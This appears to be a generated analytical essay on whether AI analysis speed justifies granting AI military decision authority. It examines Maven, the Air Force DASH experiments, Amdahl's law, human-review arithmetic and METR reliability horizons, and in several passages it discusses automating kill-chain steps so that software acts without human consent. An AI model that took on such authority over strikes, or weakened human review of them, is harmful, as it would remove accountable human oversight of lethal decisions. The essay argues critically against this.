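# Does the speed of AI analysis justify giving AI decision authority in the military?

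## The argument from speed and the terms it uses

In military decision-making, someone collects data, someone judges what the data mean, and someone with the authority to act orders a strike, a move or a warning. Armed forces have begun to hand parts of this work to artificial intelligence (AI), particularly large language models. These models, such as Claude, GPT and Gemini, are trained on text and can answer questions, write code and reason in words. They finish some tasks in seconds that take staff officers hours.

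Some officials and companies conclude from that speed that soldiers should get these tools quickly. A stronger conclusion is that the tools should make some decisions themselves, because waiting for a person wastes the time the tools have saved. Both conclusions often appear in the same document, but the second needs much more support than the first.

### The tools and their documented uses

A language model on its own returns text. Engineers turn it into an agent by connecting it to other software (a database, a map, a program that runs code) so it can carry out a task in many steps. A coding agent writes, runs and repairs programs.

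Military users access these models through platforms such as GenAI.mil, which offers commercial models to the American defence workforce of about three million people. The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* reports that GenAI.mil had 80,000 daily users at its launch in December 2025 and 1.5 million in June 2026. Their uses range from office chores to combat operations. US forces use Palantir's Maven Smart System more directly in combat, to combine intelligence data, propose targets and manage strikes. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* lists target management, planning, image detection and generative AI among its functions. A related toolkit, NGA Maven, belongs to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which interprets satellite and aerial images.

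Data analysis is the longest-standing recorded military use of AI. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* says NGA Maven finds objects faster and across more images, with accuracy that meets or exceeds human performance, though this is the agency's assessment of its own product. In Lyngaas's CNN report, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, several people familiar with operations in the 2026 war against Iran said that tools including Claude sifted satellite and signals data and flagged potential targets for commanders. (Anthropic, which makes Claude, is in a legal fight with the Pentagon. According to The Decoder, the company had insisted on restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance.) Much about the Iran campaign is still secret. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, Bateman and Manson (2026) list among the open questions which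 decisions the military is automating and how well the software performs in battle.

Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, approved an instruction on software development that took effect on 8 September 2026. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that the instruction calls AI assistance a "significant force multiplier" for speed and quality but classes AI-generated code as unverified input. All such code must pass much the same review and security testing as handwritten code, developers remain accountable for it, and a human must approve any AI-generated change to a function that matters for security or safety. Davies thus accepts the claim about speed but does not give AI authority over the changes that could do the most damage.

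KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on 10 of the more than 300 AI projects that the Pentagon is building. The ten include tools to identify targets, process surveillance and improve tactical decisions. Six of the ten officials said their teams had found risks in using the tools in operations. In *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, Tucker (2026) reports on an agent for use when a commander is choosing what to hit.

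### From sensor data to strike

A decision chain is the sequence of steps from collecting data to acting on it. At each step, someone has the authority to pass the matter on or stop it. American officers often describe the chain as an "OODA loop" (observe, orient, decide, act), a phrase from Air Force Colonel John Boyd. A decision chain that ends in a strike is called a kill chain.

Suppose a drone films a road at night. A data link carries the video to a processing centre, where a detection model marks one shape as a probable missile launcher. Somebody gives the finding a security classification, which determines who may see it, and sends it on. An analyst compares it with intercepted radio traffic and older pictures and concludes that the launcher is real and in use. A targeting officer nominates it for attack. Planners draw up courses of action, which are detailed options that state which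 forces do what and when. A commander, advised by a military lawyer, weighs the expected harm to civilians and approves one option or rejects them all. If the strike goes ahead, new pictures show what it hit, and the process starts again.

Each of those steps takes time, and so does the handling between them. Lyngaas recounts a March 2026 Palantir video in which Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, showed Maven Smart System moving a possible target into a workflow for military leaders to consider. Stanley said that people had previously moved detections by hand through eight or nine systems. In that demonstration, the software removed the manual transfer between systems, but leaders still had to consider the target.

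The Navy has drawn up a similar sequence, the "Bits2Effects Cycle". Its five stages are collecting data, transporting them, classifying them and controlling access, analysing them, and testing and using the result. Each stage depends on the one before, so the Navy can use the cycle to find the stage that is holding up the rest, according to MeriTalk's *Navy strategy outlines roadmap to weaponize data, AI*. Because the stages are linked, higher analysis speed, meaning how quickly a tool turns data into a finding, a plan or a piece of code, need not make the whole chain much faster. If the data wait six hours for a satellite link, cutting the analysis from ten minutes to ten seconds hardly changes when the commander hears of the launcher.

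### Five rungs of authority

Decision authority is the right to decide a step in the chain and have that decision acted on without anyone else's consent. It comes in degrees, and five levels are enough to distinguish them. The last column applies each level to the launcher.

| Rung | The tool | The person | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | analyses | draws the conclusion | Software marks a launcher in the video |
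| 2 | recommends | chooses | Software ranks the launcher first among twenty targets |
| 3 | acts once a person approves | consents each time | Software drafts the strike order and sends it when an officer approves |
| 4 | acts unless a person objects | watches and may veto | The order goes out after two minutes unless an officer cancels it |
| 5 | acts alone | learns of it afterwards, if at all | The order goes out |

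Software on the first two rungs is a decision support system. On rung 3 a person still holds the authority, but the value of that depends on whether they weigh the case or approve the software's suggestion without scrutiny. Automation bias, the human tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and overlook evidence against it, makes approval without scrutiny more likely. From rung 4 upward, silence counts as consent, so the tool holds the authority subject to a human veto. The value of that veto depends on how much time the person has to use it.

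The usual terms are less precise. People say that a human is "in the loop", which corresponds roughly to rung 3, or "on the loop", which corresponds roughly to rung 4. Scale AI's *The Agentic Revolution in War* (2026), a paper from a company that sells AI systems to the Pentagon, uses "on the loop" in two ways. In one passage, commanders on the loop are mission directors who provide oversight; in another, they receive "higher-level courses of action" for decision. In the second sense, the commander still approves the plan, but nobody approves the smaller actions beneath it anymore. The term "autonomous weapons" also has no agreed meaning, as Tan (2026) observes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. Asking who can stop each step, and when, is safer than relying on these terms.

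Each step of the chain therefore has its own rung, and a single system can be on rung 5 for one step and rung 2 for the next. NGA is a documented case. Breaking Defense's *'No human hands'* (Freedberg, 2025) reports that in June 2025 the agency's director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, told a conference in Washington that NGA now put a standard label, "machine-generated GEOINT", on intelligence products made by AI. (GEOINT is intelligence from imagery and maps.) He said "no human hands" took part in the dissemination and described products made entirely by machines. Whitworth retired that November, according to Hvylya's *From skeptic to true believer*, so the practice predates both the Iran war and the strategies of 2026.

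The label has a matrix showing whether a machine interpreted the image, sent out the product, or both. Whitworth wanted commanders, the defense secretary and the president to know this so that they could ask further questions. He also said that a human might need to double-check the model in targeting, warning and the safety of navigation. None of this authorizes a machine to order a strike, but sending a report is also a decision. An analyst could once have held back a doubtful finding at that point, and for these products the agency moved the decision to rung 5. With the label, some of the checking falls to the reader, who has less time for it than the analyst had and probably less skill with imagery.

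Decisions about classifying information may go the same way. In October 2026, the Pentagon launched a pilot program that will use AI to manage its classification processes (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). The Navy plans its own automated classification capability for early 2027. How much authority these systems have will depend on whether a person still confirms each marking.

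Authority can also move less visibly. Elise Annett and James Giordano of the National Defense University argue in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (2026) that AI which selects data and options for commanders already reconfigures decision-making authority, because commanders then judge the machine's priorities instead of the unfiltered situation. They want doctrine to spell out where AI informs or accelerates command decisions. Strictly, "authority" is too strong a word here, since the commander can still refuse any option on the list. But a tool that officially only analyses can hold full authority over what its users never see. If a filter passes 50 out of 1,000 images to an analyst who never sees the rest, it is on rung 1 for those 50, while for the other 950 it has made the decision and nobody was in a position to object.

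### The argument in five premises

With these terms the argument from speed can take a definite form:

1. The tools analyse faster than staff do.
2. Faster analysis gives faster decisions and better outcomes.
3. The tools are reliable enough.
4. Human review now costs more in delay than it saves in errors.
5. Authority may properly pass to the tools.

Therefore the tools should hold decision authority.

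Premise 1 is the easiest to measure but gives the conclusion the least support, because it could be true of a tool that was always wrong. Premise 2 claims both that analysis is what delays the decision and that an earlier decision is a better one. In premise 3, reliability means how often a tool's output is right under the conditions of use, and what counts as "enough" depends on the task. A tool that is right 95 times in 100 may be good enough for sorting supply requests but unusable for approving strikes. Premise 5 cannot be established by measuring speed or accuracy, because it concerns whether the law allows the transfer of authority and whether someone remains answerable afterwards.

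Premise 4 is a comparison, and a little arithmetic makes it precise. Let *p* be the share of cases in which the tool errs, *c* the share of those errors that a reviewer catches, *H* the harm from one uncaught error, and *D* the cost of the delay that one review causes. Review earns its keep when

*p* × *c* × *H* > *D*

and premise 4 amounts to the claim that the inequality has turned round. Say that the tool errs in 5% of cases and the reviewer catches half of the errors. Review is then worth the wait whenever an error does more than 40 times as much harm as the delay. For a misfiled request it may well not be. For a strike on a school it will be, unless the delay itself costs lives on a comparable scale, as it can when a missile is already in the air. (The sketch leaves out the reviewer's own mistakes, such as stopping a correct output, and those count in favour of premise 4.)

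Under the formula, premise 4 becomes easier to satisfy as *c* falls, because a reviewer who approves everything adds delay and catches nothing. An armed force that rushes or overloads its reviewers will therefore see growing evidence that seems to show it can do without them, but really shows that the review is bad.

The whole argument has to be made separately for each step and each rung. It may succeed for sending out image reports but fail for approving targets, and showing that it succeeds at rung 3 doesn't show that it succeeds at rung 4.

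### Who asserts which premise

The public case for speed in the United States rests largely on four texts from 2026. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department now calls itself the Department of War, issued an AI strategy on 9 January. President Donald Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) on 5 June, according to the Office of the Federal Register's *National Security Presidential Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026). Hung Cao, the acting Navy secretary, approved a "Strategy to Weaponize Data and Artificial Intelligence", which the Navy announced in July. Scale AI, a vendor, published a paper in January that recommends the government buy the kind of product the company makes. The theme predates the current administration. The Department of Defense's *Data, Analytics, and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Strategy*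 (2023) was subtitled "Accelerating Decision Advantage".

Premises 1 and 2 have plenty of advocates. Scale AI promises agents that plan and raise alerts at machine speed, and declares that "speed to decision is a weapons system of its own." It compares decision advantage to a chess game in which one player makes three moves for every one of the opponent's. The comparison works only if the extra moves are good ones, which is the subject of premise 3. Cao calls speed "the decisive variable in maintaining dominance", and in the U.S. Navy's *Acting Secretary of the Navy Signs Strategy to Weaponize Data* (2026) he promises "faster, better decisions", as if faster decisions were also better. The Navy's main yardstick, mean time to effect, is the time from the capture of new data to a military response, so a quick mistake scores as well as a quick success. However, Justin Fanelli, the Navy's chief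 technology officer, says in GovCIO Media & Research's *Navy CTO* that the service also judges its AI investments by cost and operational effectiveness.

Watson (2026) gives a scholarly version of premise 2 in *Algorithmic Speed and the Future of Lethality*, arguing that AI not only adds firepower but also rearranges the information and timing that make force possible. This claim is about how much speed matters and leaves open who should decide.

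Hegseth's strategy is the most emphatic of the four about speed, but it mostly concerns how fast the department acquires and updates AI rather than how fast a commander decides. Under the heading "Speed Wins", the department is to "weaponize learning speed" and treat cycle time and adoption rates as decisive (Department of War, 2026). New models are to reach users within 30 days of public release. One project, "Agent Network", does involve the decision chain. It is to develop agents for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Decision support belongs on the lower rungs, but kill chain execution could belong on any rung, and Hegseth does not specify which he means.

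Hardly anyone asserts premise 3 outright. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Trump orders agencies to make advanced models available "without delay" and to assure that the AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, but an order to assure reliability is not evidence that the tools are reliable. Scale AI, which has a commercial reason to claim reliability, calls it "a fundamental challenge" and writes that commanders must not delegate authority to a "black box" without justifiable confidence in the system. Hegseth concedes that the tools have faults but maintains that delay is worse: "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The Navy's strategy repeats the line. In AI research, alignment is the match between what a system does and what its makers and users intend, but Hegseth doesn't define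 the word.

The argument is therefore similar to premise 4, but it applies to institutions. Hegseth lists test and evaluation among possible "blockers" to rapid fielding, and sets up a board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets NSPM-11 as a similar shift, from prioritizing cautious governance to prioritizing fast adoption. These officials want to shorten the review that takes place before a tool enters service, so someone could agree with them entirely and still want an officer to approve every strike. Scale AI, by contrast, applies the argument to individual decisions, saying that humans in the loop end up "bottlenecking and stalling action".

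The government's texts contain little about premise 5, and most of it counts against the premise. NSPM-11 defines the chain of command as a succession of individuals, and holds commanders "responsible and accountable" for keeping AI use within the law and civil liberties. Its definition of controllability is more permissive. It requires the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, and a tool on rung 4 could meet that requirement. Cao's strategy creates an AI War Council to "pre-authorize wartime modifications" to, among other things, "AI deployment authorities", as quoted in DefenseScoop's *SECNAV Hung Cao unveils plan for Navy* (2026). The latter phrase most naturally refers to people's authority to deploy AI. The provision may still matter, because settling such questions in peacetime removes a point at which someone could have objected in war.

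Only Scale AI comes close to concluding that speed justifies giving AI decision authority. It expects agents to take "actions of greater consequence" while commanders step in for the most crucial decisions, and it accepts full autonomy for extended periods in some circumstances, such as when jamming cuts a system off. But it still insists that humans "own the risk".

Officials deny that any such transfer has happened. "We follow the law and humans make decisions," Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee in the spring of 2026. "AI is not making lethal decisions." According to Lyngaas, a Pentagon official added that a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the department uses autonomous capabilities. Hegseth's statement covers the last step of the chain, where a commander approves the attack. It can be literally true even when software on rung 5 decides which images an analyst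 sees and which reports go out, and the officer who approves the launcher as a target has two minutes and a ranked list.

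## How much faster AI makes military decisions

The best public measurements of AI speed in military planning come from the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of experiments the US Air Force has run in Las Vegas since 2025. They leave little doubt that premise 1, that the tools analyse faster than staff do, is true for the steps tested. For premise 2 to hold, the faster step must also shorten the whole decision, and the earlier decision must be a better one.

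### The DASH experiments

The human participants are battle managers, who direct aircraft, sensors and weapons during an operation. DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series* describes the procedure. The battle managers first work through a simulated scenario with the tools they use at their home stations, to give the Air Force a baseline. Software teams watch them and then spend two weeks writing programs to help with a single decision, such as whether an object is a target or which weapon would best destroy it. The teams test the programs in similar scenarios while the battle managers point out faults. The first sprint cut average decision time sevenfold, according to Elizabeth Frost, a research psychologist with the Air Force's 711th Human Performance Wing, in Dayton Daily News' *Air Force advances AI tools*.

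The DASH-2 experiment in July 2025 tested software for matching weapons to targets, written by six companies and one Air Force team. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that human staff had produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) divides one rate by the other and gets a 400-fold difference per plan. For a commander waiting for the full set of options, the difference is 120-fold. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the experiments, gave a much lower figure in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). He said that the machines made recommendations 16 times faster and produced 30 times as many. Perhaps he was averaging over all the teams and problems,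 but either way "400 times faster" is the most flattering description of the results.

Some of the plans would not have worked. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, General Claude gives the example of a plan that assigned a weapon with an infrared sensor to a target under cloud. Such a plan looks sensible to anyone who doesn't check the weather, so the error takes more expertise to catch than an absurd one would. The software's performance was still impressive for two weeks of programming. Ohlund said its error rates were about the same as human ones, and that a single fix would have raised one company's share of valid recommendations from about 70 percent to more than 90 percent.

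But an error rate is less useful when the software generates so many options. According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), two of the companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 30 percent were invalid, each problem would have about 90 invalid options. No officer reads 300 options, so the software ranked them. In practice, the quality of the top few matters most, and an overall validity rate doesn't measure it.

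Checking also takes time. Suppose an officer needs one minute to check each of General Claude's ten plans. The set is then ready after ten minutes and eight seconds instead of 16 minutes, and a 120-fold gain has shrunk to about 1.6-fold. (Somebody should check the staff's three plans too, but the people who wrote them at least know what they assumed.)

In September 2025, DASH-3 moved on to fuller plans, such as a long-range strike with the refuelling, jamming and reconnaissance it needs. Operators from the United States, Canada and Britain took part. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* gives the Air Force's official results. People typically took around 19 minutes to generate courses of action, and 48 percent of their options were viable and tactically valid. The AI tools took less than a minute, and the best of them reached 97 percent.

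Here the machine was faster and also made fewer mistakes, which would support premise 3 as well as premise 1. But Ohlund added several caveats in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organizers had deliberately chosen an unfamiliar scenario. Most of the participants knew air operations, and they had one hour for problems that also involved ships, satellites and electronic warfare. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare systems. The participants also had to use unclassified approximations of the classified networks and performance data they normally work with, because clearing new software for those networks can take months.

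The people and the AI tools received the same briefing of about 20 pages, and the people forgot parts of it under pressure. The company with the 97 percent tool had put a lot of work into normalizing all the briefing's data, adjusting its spreadsheets and translating its narrative passages into a form the program could use. Ohlund said none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

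Because the scenario was unfamiliar, the 48 percent probably understates how well these people plan the operations they train for. But a large war would also confront staffs with many problems they had never trained for, and a tool that can retain everything in 20 new pages would have a real advantage there. The data preparation is a more serious problem for the comparison, because somebody did that work before the timing began and would have to keep doing it in a war as the data changed.

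The comparison has two further weaknesses. First, it sets the best of several tools against typical human performance, although the best human crew presumably scored above 48 percent. Second, the sprint hardly tested the tools on weather, which they had handled badly in DASH-2. The simulation could not fully include weather, so according to Henley people introduced its effects by hand, for instance by announcing that an airfield had closed. The 97 percent score is therefore not evidence that the fault with the infrared weapon has been fixed.

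First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, an initially sceptical participant, came to trust the tools more but described some of their output as "about 80% solutions". The one-minute figure does not include the time an officer spends on the remaining 20 percent, which is part of the decision.

In May 2026 the Air Force ran a larger event, MASH, which linked three programs. The first recommended what could be done about a target, the second ranked the means of doing it, and the third added the supporting forces. Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager quoted in Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, said that a week earlier his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking, and that with the tool it completed five or six. This is in some ways the most useful figure from the series, because it covers linked steps and includes the people who use the software, but it is one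 captain's estimate, made after his team had practised for a week. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Ohlund said that data analysis was continuing and that "initial trends" showed a significant acceleration.

In another sprint in July 2026, a Space Force officer led the crew and the problems were more ambiguous. Henley claims in the official account, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, that teams of people and machines can significantly accelerate the kill chain, but gives no figures for speed or accuracy, so the 2025 figures are still the ones to debate.

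### What the Maven figures count

Advocates of military AI also cite two figures about Maven Smart System: 20 people now do the work of 2,000, and US forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign.

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, reports that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, matched the performance of the time-critical targeting cell in the 2003 Iraq war. That cell had a reputation as the most efficient in American military history. The corps had roughly 20 people in its cell, while the 2003 cell had more than 2,000. The corps used Maven in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which begin with simple simulations and end with live fire at practice targets.

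The comparison is therefore between an exercise and a war, in which the enemy hides, shoots back and jams radios. Probasco's team attended one exercise and interviewed members of the corps, Pentagon staff and contractors, whom it did not quote by name, so the evidence comes largely from people who built or used the system. At least 21 companies helped develop it, and their engineers are not counted among the 20.

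More importantly, this measures labour. If 20 people match what 2,000 did, each target takes far fewer working hours, but the commander may wait as long as before for any particular one. The army gains speed only if it puts the spare people to work on other targets at the same time, or if the software also removes waiting. According to Probasco, army leaders hope units will make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. At that rate, if all 20 members of a cell did nothing but decide, each would have 72 seconds per target.

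The Iran figure comes from the US military. Defense One's *First 24 hours of Trump's war on Iran, by the numbers* (2026) took the first day's count of more than 1,000 targets from military units' fact sheets and other statements. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the campaign, then published running totals. Naval Today's *Operation Epic Fury* (2026) repeats its 48-hour total, and CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days* (2026) and *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 29 Days* (2026) give the later totals. The last column is each total divided by the number of days.

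| Period from 28 February 2026 | Targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | more than 1,000 | 1,000 |
| First 48 hours | more than 1,250 | 625 |
| First 13 days | about 6,000 | 460 |
| First 29 days | more than 11,000 | 380 |

On these rounded counts, US forces struck about 250 new targets on the second day, a quarter of the first day's number. The drop probably occurred because the first day used up a list that planners had prepared well in advance, not because the software slowed down. In IANS's *US reveals scale of multi-domain Iran strikes*, General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the operation the culmination of "months and in some cases years of deliberate planning" against that set of targets.

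Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that CENTCOM used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets in those 24 hours. Both accounts can be true if the software updated and reordered an existing list. In that case, the number mostly reflects how many prepared strikes the United States could launch in a day, and it is poor evidence of how fast people or software made decisions.

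The later pace is better evidence, because by then the staff had to find new targets. Al-Monitor (2026) reports an estimate by researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) that the campaign settled at between 300 and 500 targets a day after three weeks. It is unclear how much of that pace is due to Maven, and the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on its performance.

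Estimates of the improvement over earlier wars also differ widely. CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, but does not name an earlier campaign as the baseline. Kane and Chaudhry say the tempo was more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion. Neither comparison separates the effect of the software from other changes since then, such as the number of aircraft in range and the accuracy of their weapons. Totals also count mistaken targets, such as a school struck on the first day, the same as correct ones.

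Kane and Chaudhry also cite a claim from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* that the program has raised the pace of targeting to 5,000 targets in a single day. If that is right, the system could supply nearly five times as many targets as US forces struck on the first day in Iran, and at least ten times as many as they struck per day once the campaign had settled. In that case, something other than the supply of targets limited the pace of strikes, perhaps munitions, aircraft or commanders' judgment about what was worth hitting, and faster targeting software would not have sped up the campaign.

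### One fast step in a slow chain

DASH-3 timed the generation of courses of action, which according to Breaking Defense is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan in the Air Force's model of battle management. The other 12 steps also take time, and nobody has published how long the full sequence takes with and without AI.

Suppose the whole process, from first sighting a target to ordering the strike, takes four hours. This is a plausible order of magnitude, since Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, said in CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war* that the turnaround for the next strike in Iran was potentially under four hours. Suppose also that planning takes 19 of the 240 minutes, as it did for the people in DASH-3, and that an AI tool cuts this to one minute. Planning is then 19 times faster, but the whole process still takes 222 minutes, which makes the decision only about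 8 percent faster.

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. If a step takes up a fraction *f* of the total time, and a tool makes that step *k* times faster, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f* / *k*)

In the example, *f* is 19/240, or about 0.08, and *k* is 19, so the whole process becomes 1.08 times as fast. Even an instantaneous planner, with *k* infinite, would raise that factor only to 1 / (1 − *f*), or 1.09. To double the speed of the whole process, tools would have to speed up steps that together take at least half of its time.

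Using AI for several consecutive steps therefore saves more time than making one step as fast as possible. If Captain Sochia's figures held in the same four-hour process, about 55 minutes of work would shrink to about ten, and the whole process would become 23 percent faster. In longer processes, speeding up a single step makes almost no difference. According to CSET, the US military plans its daily air missions on a 72-hour cycle, which saving 18 minutes would shorten by 0.4 percent.

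The formula holds only if the other steps take as long as before, and they may not. A good plan can save a round of corrections later, but three hundred options can make the commander's step longer.

It also explains where Maven's gains probably came from. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was Project Maven's founding director, said in an interview quoted by CSIS that before such technology existed, people spent about 3 percent of their time analysing data and 97 percent gathering it. He was speaking from memory and has a stake in the project, so the percentages are best treated as rough. By the formula, instant analysis alone would have made the work 3 percent faster, while instant data gathering alone would have made it more than 30 times faster. If Cukor is even roughly right, connecting the databases contributed far more to Maven's speed than any machine's judgment did.

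CSET reached a similar conclusion from two case studies, one on ammunition resupply and one on daily air missions. It thinks decision support software could shorten both processes, and that the military could even rethink the 72-hour cycle. The main obstacle is getting the data, much of which individual units keep in PowerPoint slides and spreadsheets of their own design. An army could solve that problem without giving software any decision authority.

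Admiral Brad Cooper, the CENTCOM commander, said in March 2026 that advanced AI can finish in seconds some work that once took hours or days. He may well be right about particular processes. In the same statement, which CSET quotes, he said that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when. Those decisions take longer than a few seconds.

Amdahl's law limits how much AI can shorten a single decision. The number of decisions per day can grow much more, because a staff can work on many targets at once, but the slowest step still caps it. If military lawyers can review 200 targets a day and the staff nominates 1,000 in a day, then 800 are left waiting. A commander can respond by finding more lawyers, nominating fewer targets or giving each target less review. The software's speed alone doesn't determine which response is right.

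Civilian programmers have run into the same limit. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI tools increased coding activity far more than they increased releases of finished software. A July 2026 study by He and colleagues found that output doubled while programmers reverted, or undid, no larger a share of changes than before. AI can double the amount of code without an obvious loss of quality, but people still have to decide what to build, test that the parts work together and approve the release. The steady revert rate is reassuring, but it reflects only errors that somebody noticed, and a military strike, unlike a code change, can't be undone when someone notices an error late.

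### Whether the faster side wins

Even if AI did shorten the whole decision substantially, premise 2 is true only if quicker decisions also bring better outcomes. People who argue that they do usually cite John Boyd's OODA loop.

Boyd was a fighter pilot, and his idea makes most sense in a dogfight. Each pilot observes the other, orients himself (works out what he is seeing and what it means), decides on a manoeuvre and carries it out. The manoeuvre changes what both pilots see next, so the loop starts again. A pilot who gets through it faster changes the situation before his opponent has finished reacting to the previous one. The same reasoning applies to larger forces. If one headquarters needs two hours per loop and its enemy needs five, the first has acted twice before the enemy's orders go out, and those orders are based on a situation that no longer exists. After a few rounds, the slower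 side's picture of the battle may be so out of date that its actions no longer make sense.

Speed also matters against targets that move, and even small savings can count. If a missile launcher's crew drives off 3 hours and 50 minutes after a drone first films it, the four-hour process finishes too late, but the process that takes 3 hours and 42 minutes, about 8 percent less, finishes in time. If the crew leaves after two hours, both processes are too slow. How much a saved minute helps depends on the deadline, which is why missile interception, where the deadline can be minutes or seconds away, is a special case.

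The objection to relying on tempo starts from Boyd's own account of orientation. In his fuller version of the loop, orientation is where people interpret new information through their earlier experience, culture and habits of analysis. It governs both what they look for and what they decide. The decision is a hypothesis about what will work, and the action tests it. Someone with a false picture who speeds up the loop will act on it sooner. If a staff believes a building is a barracks when it has been a clinic for three years, a plan made in eight seconds is no better than one made in 16 minutes.

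Air Force officials raised a similar objection before the sprints began. They complained in DefenseScoop's *Air Force develops new model for battle management* that industry was demonstrating its products on flawed or outdated models of battle management, which could lead to bad decisions, "albeit on a faster timeline." Brigadier General Jeff Valenzia argued that no technology would help much unless the service first understood how it made decisions.

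A decision loop also needs feedback. Suppose pictures of struck sites arrive every six hours, and a staff with fast software now makes a new decision every hour. Five of every six decisions are then made without new evidence of whether earlier strikes worked. The software lets the staff act faster, but they still learn at the old rate because observation is now the slow step.

Faster planning also lets a commander wait longer before acting. Waiting is often better, for instance when an intercepted message due in half an hour may reveal whether the launcher is a decoy. If drawing up the strike takes one minute instead of 19, the commander can start 18 minutes later and still meet the same deadline, with newer information. Ohlund described the benefit of DASH in much this way, saying that the machines explore many courses of action and people execute only some of them, "ensuring options remain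 open as the situation develops." This is a good argument for buying the tools, and using them this way gives the person who decides more to do.

There is little direct evidence on whether the faster side wins. DASH-2 pitted a red force against a blue one, but the results the Air Force has released cover the speed, number and validity of the recommendations, not whether blue did any better. The Iran totals count targets struck, which is a measure of activity, and the United States chose the opening moment after long preparation. Speed clearly can be decisive, as it is against the launcher that leaves after 3 hours and 50 minutes. But the sprints and the campaign offer almost no support for the general claim that faster decisions are better ones.

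Even where the claim is true, staff can use some of the time the tool saves to review its work. In the four-hour example, an officer could spend ten of the 18 saved minutes checking the order for infrared weapons that would be used under cloud, and the order would still go out eight minutes earlier than before.

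## What coding and reasoning scores show about reliability

Outsiders can't check premise 3, that the tools are reliable enough, against Maven Smart System's record in Iran because no data on its performance there has been published. The next best evidence is language models' scores on civilian tests, most of which involve programming. Those scores have risen very quickly, but the tests don't resemble judging a target and don't provide the error rates a commander would need to know.

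### What a time horizon measures

The most widely quoted scores come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit. METR estimates each model's time horizon, the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The time horizon does not measure how long a model can work unattended. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. A model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts its chance of success from the human time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it is 80%.

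When METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), leading models such as OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of around 110 minutes. In May 2026, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. But a model fails about half the time on tasks at its 50% horizon. At an 80% success rate, Mythos Preview's horizon drops to about four hours, according to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

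A tool that succeeds four times in five is very useful for drafting a program that somebody will test, but it is nowhere near reliable enough to approve strikes alone. METR publishes no time horizon for 99 percent success, let alone 99.9 percent, because measuring one would take many more tasks, including very short ones. The tasks would also have to be nearly flawless. If 2 in 100 were broken, a perfect model would score 98 percent, and its measured 99 percent horizon would be zero.

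METR's type of curve does allow a rough guess. Let *s* be the chance of success, *t* the length of the task, *h* the 50% horizon, and *b* a number that sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Then

*s* / (1 − *s*) = (*h* / *t*)^*b*

Mythos Preview has an 80% horizon of four hours. If we take *h* as 16 hours, 0.8/0.2 and 16/4 both equal 4, so *b* is 1. At 99% success, the left side is 0.99/0.01, or 99, so *t* is 16 hours divided by 99, or about ten minutes. At 99.9% success, *t* is about one minute.

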